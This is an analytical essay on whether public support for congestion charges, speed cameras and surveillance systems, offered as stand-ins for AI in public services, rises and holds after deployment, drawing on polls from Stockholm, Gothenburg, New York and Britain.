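# Does public acceptance of AI systems ratchet once they are deployed?

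## What would it mean for acceptance to ratchet?

The acceptance ratchet is the claim that public support for a system rises once the system is in use and then does not fall back. The systems are those that public bodies use to watch people, enforce rules on them or decide their cases: road cameras, police databases, facial recognition and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Because the claim has two parts, evidence that support rose does not show that the increase will last.

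If support reliably follows deployment, an agency facing a hostile public doesn't need to persuade anyone before switching a system on. It can wait a year and cite the next poll as approval. People already argue this way about road charges. When New York's governor hesitated in 2024 over a fee for driving into central Manhattan, Vital City's *Congestion Pricing Lessons from London and Stockholm* predicted that "much of the opposition would fall away" if she pressed ahead. Years earlier, Jonas Eliasson, who had steered the introduction of Stockholm's charge, gave New York officials similar advice, which Streetsblog New York City summarized as "Just do it" in *Congestion Pricing Was Unpopular in Stockholm Until People Saw It in Action* (2017). In *The New York congestion charge*, a plan for a survey of the launch, Carattini, Hall and colleagues (2024) expect politicians to experiment more readily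 with unpopular policies if they have evidence that popularity may come later.

The advice may well be sound for a traffic fee. A police force that wants a facial recognition network could use the same argument, but the argument would fail if support for such networks follows a different pattern.

### The ratchet in institutions

Political economists already use the idea of a ratchet to explain the growth of government. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that government grows abruptly in wars and depressions, then shrinks, but stays larger than it would have been had it kept growing at its old pace. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, Higgs describes how wartime powers became embedded in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Karpa applies the idea to surveillance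 in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*. Face databases and data-sharing agreements may outlast the administration that set them up, and nobody can undo the collection of data that agencies have already shared.

In the institutional ratchet, powers and systems rarely go away once they are in place, whatever the public thinks. Higgs still linked this ratchet to public opinion. *As Governments Remove Some/Most Covid Restrictions* (Woskow, 2022) reposts a summary in which he lists legal inertia and the people who benefit from new agencies among the causes, but thinks the public's "becoming accustomed" to new powers is perhaps the most important.

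If he is right about that, the two ratchets will often move together, but they don't have to. *Ctrl-Shift* (Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles, 2021) reviews American polling around the attacks of September 11, 2001. Support for giving up civil liberties in exchange for security jumped after the attacks, then returned to roughly its earlier level. The surveillance systems built in the meantime stayed. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, complains that Americans soon wanted smaller government again "and yet we're still stuck with a surveillance state".

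A system could also be removed while public support for it is growing. In February 2025, a month after New York's congestion charge began, the Trump administration ordered the federal transport department to withdraw its approval. That same month Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, found that supporters of the charge had come to outnumber opponents. The order went to court and the charge kept running, but a win for the administration would have ended it.

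One objection to Higgs also applies to opinion data. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), pointed to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. A table in Higgs's own encyclopedia entry shows Swedish public spending rising from 10.4% of economic output in 1913 to 64.1% in 1996. If government would have grown anyway, it is a mistake to attribute that growth to a crisis. Likewise, if polls show more support for a camera after it is installed, support might have risen without it.

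### Paths that support can take

Support can do at least five things around a launch, and each takes different data to see.

| Path | Readings that would show it |
|---|---|
| Lasting rise | One before launch and several over the following years, including some after a scandal or a price rise |
| Dip, then rise | One well before launch, one just before it, several after |
| No change | The same question on both sides of the launch, with samples large enough to exclude a small rise |
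| Rise that fades | An early reading after launch and later ones to set against it |
| Collapse | Readings on both sides of whatever turned opinion |

Acceptance ratchets when support rises and then holds, whether or not a majority favours the system. Support that climbs from 20% to 30% and stays there has ratcheted, but a constant 70% doesn't count because support never rose.

The dip is common enough in road charging to have a nickname. *Wednesday's Headlines* (Streetsblog New York City, 2025) printed Daniel Firth's chart of the "Valley of Political Death", the slump in approval in the weeks before a charge starts. Because of this slump, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose support is 45% when a city announces a scheme, 35% on the eve of launch and 45% a year later. Support has risen ten points since the eve of launch but hasn't changed since the announcement. Measuring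 from the low point therefore makes it easier to claim a ratchet, even when support has only returned to its earlier level.

Fading is harder to detect because it means tracking opinion for years. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging*, a study of Bergen in Norway, describes the city's introduction of a ring of toll booths around its centre in 1986. In a newspaper poll, 13% were in favour and 54% against. Within a year, 50% were in favour and 36.5% against, which would have looked like a ratchet at the time. Three decades later, a protest movement called "Enough is enough!" was demonstrating against the city's tolls and planning to run candidates for the council. The study includes no later poll on the 1986 question, so support may have fallen or a minority may have become louder, but in either case the first-year rise is weak evidence of a ratchet.

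A single bad poll doesn't settle much either. Siena College asked registered voters in New York State several times in 2025 whether the Manhattan charge should be kept or eliminated. In March, 33% wanted to keep it and 40% wanted to eliminate it (*Hochul*, 2025). In May the split was 39% to 41%, and in June, according to Siena College (2025), it was 37% to 44%. The shift from May to June might mean support was starting to fade, but it might also be noise, since the March poll had a margin of error of 4.3 points.

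### Which question, and put to whom

An adoption question is about whether a system should be introduced or used. A retention question is about whether a system already in use should stay or go. Retention questions can draw more favorable answers, partly because an arrangement gets extra support simply for being the current one, which is called the status quo effect.

The gap can be large. The Partnership for New York City's *Poll* (2025) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,203 registered voters in New York State, taken a month after congestion pricing launched. It found that 27% supported the charge and 47% opposed it, but 59% said yes when asked whether President Trump should "allow congestion pricing in New York City to continue". Many people, then, would tolerate a charge they did not support. Some may also have been objecting to a president overruling their state, so the whole 32-point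 difference can't be attributed to the status quo effect. Results also vary between polls that ask about keeping the charge. A month later, a Siena College poll of the state's registered voters found only 33% in favor of keeping it. That poll's question offered a middle position and presented the governor's case alongside the president's.

It matters who answers each survey. In a repeated cross-section, a new sample answers the same question each time, and the Bergen toll study is a good example. In 2016 the city replaced its flat toll with one that was higher at rush hour and lower at other times. Researchers ran two telephone surveys before the change and three after, the last two years later, with 600 to 639 people in each. Only the tense of the question changed, from "is going to introduce" to "has introduced". On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), average support went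 from 3.85 to 3.78, even though queues had shortened. The published standard errors allow for a rise of about a tenth of a point at most. This is evidence of no change, which a small poll could not provide just by failing to detect a rise. However, the finding concerns a new price on an old toll ring that people in Bergen had been arguing about since 1986.

A panel survey questions the same people more than once, so it can show individual changes of mind, whereas a cross-section shows only the net result. Yang used the polling company YouGov to survey people in and around New York City and upstate, and re-interviewed some of them in later rounds. Between October 2024 and February 2025, before and after the toll's launch, total support rose from 38% to 41% and opposition fell from 41% to 33%. Among those who had been "maybe opposed", 19% had moved to "maybe support". However, the toll proposed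 in October was $15 and drivers were charged $9 at launch, so even re-interviewing the same people can't separate the effect of the launch from that of the 40% reduction.

Panels also lose respondents over time. Carattini and colleagues expected about half of theirs to drop out between two waves six months apart, and worried that those who stayed might give the answers they thought researchers wanted. To address this, they add new respondents to the second wave and compare them with the returning ones.

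Their plan also includes what most polling on deployed systems lacks, a comparison with places where nothing changed. The calculation is simple:

effect of deployment = (after − before, where the system started) − (after − before, where it did not)

If support rises eight points in New York and five in Boston, only the three-point difference can be attributed to the launch. The plan called for 4,000 respondents in the New York area and 1,125 in each of Boston, Chicago, Philadelphia and Washington. Because news from New York might also change opinion in Boston, the plan included 2,000 people in London and 1,500 in Singapore, who have lived with charges for years and have less to learn. An earlier Swiss study of fees on household rubbish, which Carattini and colleagues cite, also used places with long exposure as a comparison. It found that support rose substantially where the fee was new but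 did not change in places that had charged it for years.

### How to find a rise that isn't there

The easiest way is to change the question. In December 2024 Siena College asked New Yorkers whether they supported the governor's decision to bring in the $9 charge, and 29% did while 51% did not. The May 2025 question was about keeping or eliminating it. Streetsblog New York City conceded that the wording "wasn't exactly the same" but still announced a 20-point swing, because the deficit had shrunk from 22 points to two. Some of that swing may be real. But a plain support-or-oppose question in the February Morning Consult poll had produced almost the same result as in December, so a good part of the swing could come from asking about keeping the charge instead of introducing it. The name of the charge can have a similar effect. As *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* points out, "road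 toll" brings to mind people's feelings about tolls and taxes, while "environmental charge" brings to mind their feelings about the environment.

Dropping the "don't knows" can also exaggerate a rise in support. In Yang's figures, the neutral and unsure share grew from 21% to 26% as opponents softened. When they are excluded, support rises from about 48% to 55%, which turns a three-point gain into a seven-point one and a minority into a majority.

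The Partnership for New York City, which paid for the poll, is a business group that favours the charge. Its release led with the 59% who would let the charge continue and put the 27% who supported it further down, under the heading "Overall Support Remains Steady". Nothing in the release is false and, to the group's credit, it includes both numbers. A company selling cameras has the same incentive to choose the question with the more favourable result, and may not publish the other one.

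Asking people whether they have changed their minds can't replace surveying their opinions before and after a change. According to the Bergen study's account of Eliasson's work, more than half of respondents said they had not changed their minds after Stockholm introduced its congestion charge, although the before-and-after surveys showed that opinion had shifted. Self-reports could just as easily show a shift that didn't happen, if people want to seem open-minded.

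Selective deployment is a subtler problem. If officials install a system only in districts that already want it, high support afterwards doesn't show that opinion changed. Officials can also choose places where the system is bound to look good. In the University of Aberdeen's *Congestion charging more likely to be accepted if public experience trial period*, the researcher Schuitema recommends holding trials "in a location where you are sure that the effects will be positive". That is sensible advice for a city that wants to win a vote, but it means that "after" polls overrepresent places where the system was likely to do well. Edinburgh and Greater Manchester rejected their road charges before launch, so nobody can know how opinion there would have moved.

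Last, national opinion changes for reasons unrelated to any one deployment. Goetzen and colleagues asked Americans the same questions in 2019, 2020 and 2021, always with an "unsure" option. Acceptance of the government collecting data on everyone to look for terrorist threats fell between 2019 and 2020 and stayed down. A city that switched on surveillance cameras early in 2020 and polled residents that summer might have recorded a loss of support that the cameras didn't cause. In the months after September 11, a similar poll would have shown a misleading rise in support.

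### The test, and the technologies to apply it to

A claim that acceptance ratchets therefore has to meet three conditions. Support must rise after deployment, the rise must exceed the general trend, and the gain must survive bad news, such as a wrongful arrest, a data leak, a price rise, or a new government with other uses for the records. A system that has never had bad news has not met the last condition, even if it polls well. New York's charge had gained some support by February 2025, but it was only one month old and there was no comparison city, so nobody could yet call the gain a ratchet.

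For AI itself, data that could meet these conditions hardly exist. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found a lack of high-quality studies that track opinion over time. The shortage is worst for autonomous AI, meaning systems that take decisions or actions without a person approving each one. Older and simpler technologies have to stand in:

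- Camera-enforced road charges bill drivers automatically for entering a zone, and they have the best before-and-after polling of any system here.
- Speed cameras turn a measurement into a penalty with little human judgement, and drivers have lived with them for decades.
- Facial recognition is already AI. Its most contested form, live facial recognition, compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist in real time.
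- State surveillance, the bulk collection of phone, internet and other records, shows what happens to support when secrets come out.
- Licence plate readers record passing number plates and check or store them in a searchable database, and they supply the clearest American case of opinion turning against a system already in use.

In these cases, as with AI in public services, a machine watches or sorts nearly everyone in its path, and opting out is difficult or impossible. The comparison is weakest where the machine has to judge. A speed camera applies one published rule that any driver can check against a speedometer, whereas an AI system that ranks benefit claims gives claimants no comparable rule to check.

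## Does support rise once camera-enforced road charges begin?

Support for a road charge usually falls as the launch approaches and rises once people have lived with it for a few months. In Stockholm, the best-documented case, support doubled between 2005 and 2011, then dropped by about ten points when the price went up. In Gothenburg, support rose at first and then declined.

The technology is old by the standards of AI. A camera photographs each car's number plate as the car crosses a line around the city centre, software reads the plate, and the system bills the owner. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson, 2018) reports that a quarter of users in Sweden pay by direct debit and the rest get a monthly invoice. New York's charge also uses "camera-based enforcement", according to Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing*. The software looks up a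 price without assessing the driver, though no official approves each bill.

These charges are unusually easy to study. A charge starts on a known date across the whole city, so researchers can clearly separate opinion before it from opinion after. Disputes over the charge begin years earlier, so pollsters have a reason to ask about it well before launch. Traffic counts then show whether the charge worked, and researchers can compare what people believe about it with what happened on the roads. Researchers have none of these advantages when a police force adds cameras street by street without announcing them.

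### Stockholm, from broken promise to consensus

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised no road tolls in the next term. The Social Democrats won, but they needed the Green party's support to govern nationally, so they gave in to its demand for a full-scale trial of congestion charging in the capital. Eliasson's *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* describes the fury that followed, when 39% of newspaper articles about the charge were negative and 3% were positive. Opponents called for a referendum, confident they would win. Politicians agreed but scheduled it for September 2006, after the trial, and Eliasson thinks this timing was crucial.

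The trial began in January 2006. Traffic into and out of the inner city settled at about 22% below its 2005 level, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%. Press coverage became favourable overall, with 42% of articles positive and 22% negative. The charge had been suspended by the time the city voted, and 53% of valid votes were for bringing it back permanently. Some surrounding municipalities held their own non-binding votes. Including those votes gives a majority against the charge, but only municipalities with centre-right majorities and polls showing opposition to it had chosen to vote.

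On the same day, the centre-right parties, which had opposed the charge, won power in both the city and the country. They had promised to respect the referendum, so they reinstated the charge in 2007. By then they had negotiated a large package of transport investment, with the charge's revenue reserved for a new motorway bypass. Within a few years no party wanted to abolish the charge.

Eliasson pieced together six surveys from this period. Each one included a question about how people would vote in a referendum on the charge.

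| Survey | Area and responses | Yes, leaving out "don't know" | Yes, as a share of everyone | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | County, 1,600 | 43% | 38% | 11% |
| 2005, just before the trial | County, 1,600 | 34% | 30% | 10% |
| 2006, four months into the trial | County, 1,600 | 53% | 49% | 8% |
| 2007, after the charge returned | City, 3,040 | 65% | 52% | 19% |
| 2010 | City, 2,946 | 67% | 50% | 20% |
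| 2011 | Urban core, 1,837 | 68% | 57% | 15% |

The third column is the series people usually quote, and it looks like a clear example of an acceptance ratchet. The samples differ, but too little to explain the rise. Where Eliasson could compare the two areas in the same survey, support was about three points higher in the city than in the county, so surveying only the city may account for a few points of the jump between 2006 and 2007.

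Between 2006 and 2007, support rose by 12 points among people with an opinion but by only three points among everyone surveyed, because opposition fell from 43% to 28% while the share answering "don't know" more than doubled. The surveys can't show who changed their answers, but it looks as though many opponents stopped minding before they became supporters. An agency could reasonably call that acceptance, though hardly enthusiasm. Eliasson suggests that fewer people hold a view on an issue once the controversy has died down.

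Daily experience is also unlikely to explain the 2007 jump, because the charge was off for about a year between the two surveys. During that time there was a referendum, a change of government and a deal that committed every major party to the charge. Stockholm is therefore evidence about a deployment with a public vote partway through, and a city that skipped the vote might not get the same result.

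A survey question about how someone would vote on "congestion charges in Stockholm" also changes meaning once the charge exists. In 2005 it was about adopting the charge, but afterwards it was closer to a question about keeping it. Hamilton, Eliasson and colleagues, who ran the 2011 survey, note in *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) that they asked Stockholm residents about abolishing the charge. So some of the rise from 34% to 53% may be a status quo effect. The later rise from 53% to 68% is harder to explain this way, since by 2006 people were already judging a charge they knew.

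Hamilton and colleagues gave nearly the same survey to people in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no congestion charge. Excluding "don't know" answers, 36% in Helsinki and 32% in Lyon would have voted for one, compared with 68% in Stockholm. Support in Stockholm was 34% just before its trial, so the three cities may once have held similar views. Helsinki and Lyon are weak controls, because neither has a 2005 figure to show how opinion was changing without a charge. Helsinki was also debating a more intrusive scheme, with satellite units in every vehicle and a fee per kilometre, and in Lyon an attempt to toll a new ring road in 1997 had ended in boycotts and wrecked toll barriers. Even so, a gap of more than 30 points is too large to be explained by differences in wording or local history alone, and it remained after Hamilton and colleagues controlled for car ownership, expected payments and political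 attitudes.

### Support rose among people who paid and people who saw no benefit

Eliasson split the Stockholm surveys by how often people paid the charge, or expected to pay it, and found that support rose in every group. The obvious explanation for the rise is that drivers expected chaos, got shorter queues and changed their minds, but then support should have risen most among people who gained or who noticed the improvement.

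| Share who would vote yes, leaving out "don't know" | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent payers | 21% | 15% | 30% | 53% |
| Occasional payers | 29% | 24% | 44% | 63% |
| Car owners who never pay | 47% | 32% | 53% | 69% |
| People without a car | 68% | 62% | 77% | 83% |

By 2011 even a majority of the most frequent payers supported the charge, up from 15% just before the trial. The drop in support before launch was largest among car owners who did not expect to pay anything, which is hard to explain if people were simply working out what the charge would cost them.

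The top row compares two differently defined groups of frequent payers. The 2005 group was people who would have paid often if they had kept driving as before, while the 2011 group was people who still drove across the line almost every day or several times a week. Drivers who hated the charge enough to give up the trip had left the group, and those who remained may have found the faster journey worth the money. Some of the rise within the row could therefore have happened without anyone changing their mind. This can't explain the rise in the city as a whole, because moving people between groups doesn't change the total.

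Beliefs about the charge's benefits ended the period close to where they began. The share who thought it would cut congestion a lot was 25% in 2004, 19% in 2005, 31% during the trial, 15% in 2010 and 22% in 2011. The share who saw no benefit was 22% just before launch and 24% in 2011. Yet support for the charge among those who saw no benefit more than tripled from its lowest point, and among those who saw some benefit it rose from 35% to a peak of 77%.

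At any one time, people who believed in the charge's benefits were much more likely to support it, but the spread of that belief explains only a small part of the rise in support. Eliasson estimated this by holding opinion within each belief group at its 2004 level and changing only the sizes of the groups. The 2011 figures are less comparable than the rest because that year's survey asked about beliefs differently (what would happen to congestion if the charge ended). Still, the finding is evidence against the view that a system wins people over purely by working.

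People also tended to forget that they had changed their minds. Between the 2005 and 2006 surveys, the share of all respondents who would vote yes rose by 19 points. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive that year, which is plausible because some existing supporters may also have warmed to the charge. When the researchers asked again in 2007, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. The 2007 survey covered only the city, but a three-point difference between city and county can't explain a gap that size. Relying on people's memories in 2007 would therefore have suggested that the trial had changed few minds.

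Car owners also underestimated how much their own driving had changed. In 2006, 75% said they made as many trips across the charging line as before. Their answers implied a cut of 5% to 10% in car trips, but private trips actually fell by around 30%.

### What happened when the price went up

Support for Stockholm's road charge kept rising after Eliasson's last survey and passed 70% in 2013. In January 2016 the peak charge rose from €2 to €3.50 per crossing. The charge also began to apply on the Essinge bypass, which had been the only free road between the north and south of the city. Support dropped to 60%, its first fall since the launch.

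Accounts of this period conflict. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017) write in *The Swedish Congestion Charges* that public support "is still increasing in Stockholm", but the most recent Stockholm survey they describe is from 2013. Börjesson added the 2016 result a year later and reported the fall, so her later account is the one to rely on. The OECD's summary of *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* says support in the two cities declined "slightly" after the changes. That understates the fall in Stockholm, where support dropped by more than ten points, most of the way back to its 2006 level.

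How much of the gain in support lasted depends on the baseline. Support in the city was a little under 40% on the eve of the trial, and by 2016, ten years and one steep price rise after launch, it had lost about a third of its gain from that level. It was still some 15 points higher than in 2004, before the slump, when it was just over 45%.

Support for charging drivers to use the bypass rose even as support for the system as a whole fell. In 2013, 47% of city residents were in favour of the bypass charge. In 2016, with the charge in place, 53% were. The rise is modest and might partly be noise, but it fits the usual pattern of support growing after launch. So introducing a new part of a system can increase acceptance of that part even while the whole system becomes less popular.

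Börjesson offers several possible reasons for the overall fall without choosing between them. The increase was large. Peak traffic fell by only 5%, too little for most travellers to notice. The revenue was going into rail projects with poor returns, which made the charge look more like an ordinary tax. She also suspects that when a price rise is aimed at raising money, people learn that officials can increase a charge at will once it exists. If she is right, this is a form of function creep, in which a tool people accepted for managing traffic became a source of revenue.

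Support in Gothenburg followed a pattern similar to Stockholm's. It was just over 30% in 2011 and had slipped to 27% shortly before the charge began in January 2013. It then rose, reaching 51% in a poll in autumn 2014. Börjesson cites her earlier work, which attributes the rise to the status quo effect. The peak charge went up by 22% in January 2015, a year before Stockholm's increase. Support then fell, and it was still declining when Börjesson wrote in 2018.

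Gothenburg's politicians designed the charge from the start to pay for a package of transport projects, above all a rail tunnel called the West Link. According to Börjesson and Kristoffersson, the 2015 increase was needed to fund the package and was not justified by congestion. Support for the West Link was also falling as criticism of its cost grew. The city depends more on cars than Stockholm does, with public transport carrying about a quarter of the relevant trips, and it never had much congestion. It is hard to say which of these factors hurt support for the charge.

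Gothenburg held its referendum in September 2014, nearly two years after the charge began, and a majority voted to abolish it. Börjesson's papers report the share as 55%, while the slides for a talk, *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges* (Börjesson, 2017), give 57%, perhaps because only one figure includes blank ballots. The vote was only advisory, and the city's decision-makers kept the charge because its revenue was already paying for the package. The price rose four months after the vote.

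That outcome is a clear example of the institutional ratchet without an acceptance ratchet. The Swedish government borrows to build the projects and repays the loans from the charge, which commits the revenue for decades. The charge did not need to win public support to survive, because abolishing it would have caused a budget shortfall.

The vote also raises doubts about the polls. The 51% in favour comes from a survey taken just after a referendum in which the charge lost. Börjesson and Kristoffersson don't know why the two differ, but they suggest that undecided people, 22% of the sample, may have leaned against the charge when they had to vote, or that people who liked it were more willing to answer the survey. In Stockholm, 53% supported the charge both in the survey during the trial and in the referendum, so polls on road charges can be accurate. But a small poll majority for a system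 already in use may disappear when people can vote to end it.

### New York and London

New York's polls are closer together in time but harder to compare. Siena has asked voters about the Manhattan charge since it was only an idea, and its question has changed with the policy. In January 2019, 52% of people in the state supported the charge, according to Streetsblog New York City. After officials set a price of $15 and a start date of 30 June 2024, ABC7 New York reported that 64% opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul then paused the plan. Brachfeld (2024), in *Congestion pricing*, reported that 45% of voters approved of the pause, nearly twice as many as opposed it. In August, 59% wanted her to stop the charge for good, according to Streetsblog New York City. She revived it at $9, and it began on 5 January 2025.

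| Siena poll | What the question was about | For the charge | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | The general idea | 52% | |
| Before the planned June 2024 start | A $15 toll | 33% | 64% |
| August 2024 | Stopping it permanently | | 59% |
| December 2024 | The revived $9 toll | 29% | 51% |
| March 2025 | Keeping or eliminating it | 33% | 40% |
| May 2025 | Keeping or eliminating it | 39% | 41% |
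| June 2025 | Keeping or eliminating it | 37% | 44% |

As in Sweden, opinion was less hostile after the launch than in the weeks before it. But support in every poll after the launch was well below the 52% recorded in 2019, when people did not yet have to picture paying a specific amount on a specific date.

Support recovered mainly in the city. Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2024) found that 56% of city voters opposed the charge before launch and 32% supported it. In March 2025, NY1's *Congestion pricing disapproval falls* (2025) reported that 42% of city voters wanted to keep the charge and 35% wanted it gone. In the suburbs, 30% wanted to keep it and 48% didn't. By June, Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) found 29% of suburban voters in favor and 58% against. These subsamples are small, so the figures are imprecise, but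 nothing in them suggests that suburban drivers were getting used to the charge.

Party politics also makes the polls harder to interpret. Democrats were split 40% to 42% on the $9 charge in December. By June they favoured keeping it by 51% to 30%, while three-quarters of Republicans wanted it scrapped. In between, President Trump had tried to end the charge and Hochul had become its champion. *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) traces her reversal. From March on, Siena's question named both Trump and Hochul. Some Democrats may have warmed to the charge because traffic improved and others because Trump opposed it, but the polls can't separate the two effects.

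A second pollster's results make the rise in support look even smaller. In 2018 Quinnipiac University found New York City voters against congestion pricing by 52% to 42%. Streetsblog New York City's *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018) described this result as what such polls always find. In March 2025, two months after the launch, Quinnipiac University (2025) found city voters against the toll by 54% to 41%, almost the same as seven years earlier.

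Siena's and Quinnipiac's March polls, published within days of each other, found almost the same share of New York City voters in favour of the toll, at 42% and 41%. Opposition was 54% in Quinnipiac's poll, which asked about the toll itself, and 35% in Siena's, which asked about eliminating it and offered a middle position. As a result, only Siena found more voters in favour than against. Quinnipiac's voters also disapproved of Trump's attempt to end the toll, by 49% to 45%. In New York, asking whether to keep the toll seems to have reduced opposition without adding supporters.

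Since the middle of 2025, supporters have relied more on results and elections than on polls. The charge cut the number of vehicles entering the zone by 27 million, or 11%, in its first year, according to *Less Traffic, Better Transit*, published by the MTA, the transit authority that collects the money. Kessler (2026) said in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, written for an advocacy group that September, that polling had "flipped" almost immediately. Siena's polls show this among city voters in early 2025, but statewide, more people wanted to eliminate the charge than keep it in all three polls after launch.

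Colon (2026) reported approvingly in *Election Recap* that voters re-elected Hochul in November 2026 and rejected several of the charge's opponents. This shows that a politician can introduce an unpopular charge and survive, but not that the charge became popular. Many people were evidently prepared to vote for Hochul despite the charge. In a June 2025 Siena Research Institute poll, more voters wanted to eliminate it than keep it, yet she led each of her possible Republican challengers by at least 20 points.

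People often cite London, which started charging drivers in 2003, as a success. Börjesson and Kristoffersson list it with Milan and Norwegian cities as places where support rose after introduction, but they give no poll figures for London. It therefore provides little evidence of how large the rise was or whether it lasted.

### How road charges differ from surveillance

The cameras around Stockholm read licence plates, like the ones police use. Some of the public reaction to congestion charges may carry over to police cameras, since Hamilton and colleagues found that people who dislike speed cameras also tend to dislike congestion charges. But people are in very different positions to judge the two kinds of system.

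Drivers in Stockholm can check their monthly invoice against the listed price for each half-hour of the day. If the system misreads a plate, the error appears on a bill. People usually get no notice when their plate or face goes into a police database, and they may learn of an error only when officers act on it. A year after a road charge begins, people are therefore judging something they have seen in operation, whereas their opinion of a surveillance system may rest mostly on having heard little about it. One news story can change that.

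The benefits of a charge are also publicly visible. Anyone in Stockholm could see emptier streets in January 2006, and the newspapers reported them. Police can point to crimes solved, but residents can't see how many of those crimes the cameras helped to solve. This difference may matter less than it seems, given how much support rose among Stockholmers who saw no benefit. But visible results gave politicians and journalists a reason to change their tone, which could have influenced people who noticed nothing on their own commute.

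Road charges and surveillance also burden people differently. A charge takes a small, known sum from many drivers, and even price increases are familiar events with a stated amount and date. Support in Stockholm fell by more than ten points after one such increase. Surveillance does most people no harm they notice, but it can seriously harm a few through a wrongful stop or a leaked record. The Swedish surveys include no incident of that kind, so they can't show how much of the gain in support would have survived one.

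## How has opinion on speed cameras changed over decades of use?

Speed cameras have not become steadily more popular. British opinion of them was poor in the mid-2000s, more than a decade after the first one was installed, then improved for about ten years and levelled off. In Northern Ireland, support has been high since 2007, with no lasting rise. Several American cities have voted against cameras, and in 2025 Ontario's government banned them even though more residents opposed the ban than wanted it.

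Speed cameras are a simpler technology than AI, but they are also older, which makes them useful evidence. British drivers have lived with them for more than thirty years, whereas the Stockholm surveys stop ten years after the road charge began.

### Britain since 1992

Britain's first speed camera was installed at Twickenham Bridge in 1992. Burnt-out cameras were a common sight in the early days, according to Bennetts' *Are Brits putting faith in speed cameras?* (2018). But when Corbett and Simon surveyed 6,879 drivers in five police areas between 1993 and 1996 for *The effects of speed cameras* (1999), most drivers in every survey were in favour of the cameras.

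In Surrey, Corbett and Simon questioned drivers before a camera was installed and again two, six and eight months after it started working. Drivers slowed down and thought they were more likely to be caught, but their other beliefs about cameras hardly changed. Across the whole study, the share of drivers with a positive view grew wherever the researchers measured attitudes more than once. This mildly supports an acceptance ratchet, though the evidence covers only months and comes from people who chose to return a postal questionnaire.

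The longest official record comes from the British Social Attitudes survey, which asks a new sample of adults each time whether they agree with a set of statements. The 2017 survey had a sample of 2,963 and a response rate of 46% (Cummings 2018, *British Social Attitudes Survey 2017*). The government then moved its transport questions to a new online survey, described in the Department for Transport's *National Travel Attitudes Study* (2019).

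| Share who agree | Worst reading | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 (new survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Speed cameras save lives" | 42% (2005) | 56% | 60% | 59% |
| "There are too many speed cameras" | 47% (2008) | 32% | 29% | |
| "Speed cameras are mostly there to make money" | 58% (2004) | 48% | 42% | 41% |

The 2016 column is from the Department for Transport's *British Social Attitudes Survey 2016*. The 2019 survey had only 1,384 respondents, all in England, and the department advises caution in comparing it with earlier years. Opinion seems to have levelled off, but one wave of a new survey isn't enough to establish that.

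Opinion of speed cameras was at its worst in surveys taken 12 to 16 years after the first camera. If acceptance simply ratcheted, hostility would have been greatest around launch and fallen every year after. In 2005, 42% of people thought cameras saved lives, but that was the first survey in the series, so belief may have been higher before then or may always have been low. The share who said there were "too many" cameras was also first measured in 2005 and peaked in 2008, so on that measure opinion was still getting worse 16 years after the first camera.

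The later improvement is real, but it is hard to attribute to familiarity. If living with cameras made people accept them, opinion would probably have started improving before the late 2000s. Opposition to speed bumps fell over roughly the same period, from 41% in 2009 to 30% in 2017, so people may have become more tolerant of measures that slow traffic. Fewer people may also have complained of "too many" cameras because governments stopped adding them. In 2010 the government ended new funding for fixed cameras, as What Car?'s *Motorists accept speed cameras says AA* reported at the time, and some areas switched theirs off.

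Many of the critics became neutral, much as opponents of Stockholm's charge moved to "don't know". Between 2008 and 2017 the share who thought there were too many cameras fell by 18 points, but the share who disagreed rose by only seven. None of the three statements is about whether Britain should keep its cameras. Someone can believe that cameras save lives and still want them removed, or think there are too many and still want to keep some of them.

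### What the motoring organisations found

Motoring organisations do ask about acceptance in their polls, and their figures are higher. By 2010, the AA, a breakdown service with millions of members, had been asking them about cameras for ten years, and its president said acceptance had been around 70% throughout. Acceptance then rose from 69% in 2009 to 75% in 2010, according to Road Safety GB's *Safety cameras receive 'highest ever levels of support'* (2010). Sampling error can't explain the rise, because 18,251 members answered in 2010, but AA members are not the general public.

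Oxfordshire was among the areas that turned off their cameras that year, after its road safety budget was cut. On the day the AA published its poll, the county agreed to turn them back on. RoadSafe's *Support for cameras reaches record level* put support in Oxfordshire at 77% and suggested that an increase in speeding had shocked residents. The AA also wondered whether talk of losing cameras had made them more popular. If so, the prospect of removal produced the biggest one-year gain in support in the AA's record, after support had changed very little over a decade of use.

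The Institute of Advanced Motorists (IAM), a road safety charity, found a similar improvement. IAM's *Speed cameras* reports that the share of drivers who were unsupportive fell from 30% in 2007 to 18% in 2013. Acceptance slipped to 80% in 2013. IAM put the fall at one point, though Road Safety GB's *Cameras becoming more acceptable* (2012) had given the previous figure as 82%. Either change is too small to mean much. The share who thought cameras helped to reduce injuries fell more, by six points to 79%, according to ITS International's *Less support for speed cameras in 2013* (2013).

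In October 2014 IAM surveyed 1,001 drivers and found that 80% of low-mileage drivers, 79% of medium-mileage drivers and 72% of high-mileage drivers considered speed cameras acceptable. Acceptance had therefore not collapsed after slipping in 2013. That year IAM introduced the question with the words "It is now common for the authorities to use speed cameras", then asked how acceptable this was. Reminding people that cameras are common probably raises reported acceptance, and it makes the question closer to one about keeping cameras than about introducing them.

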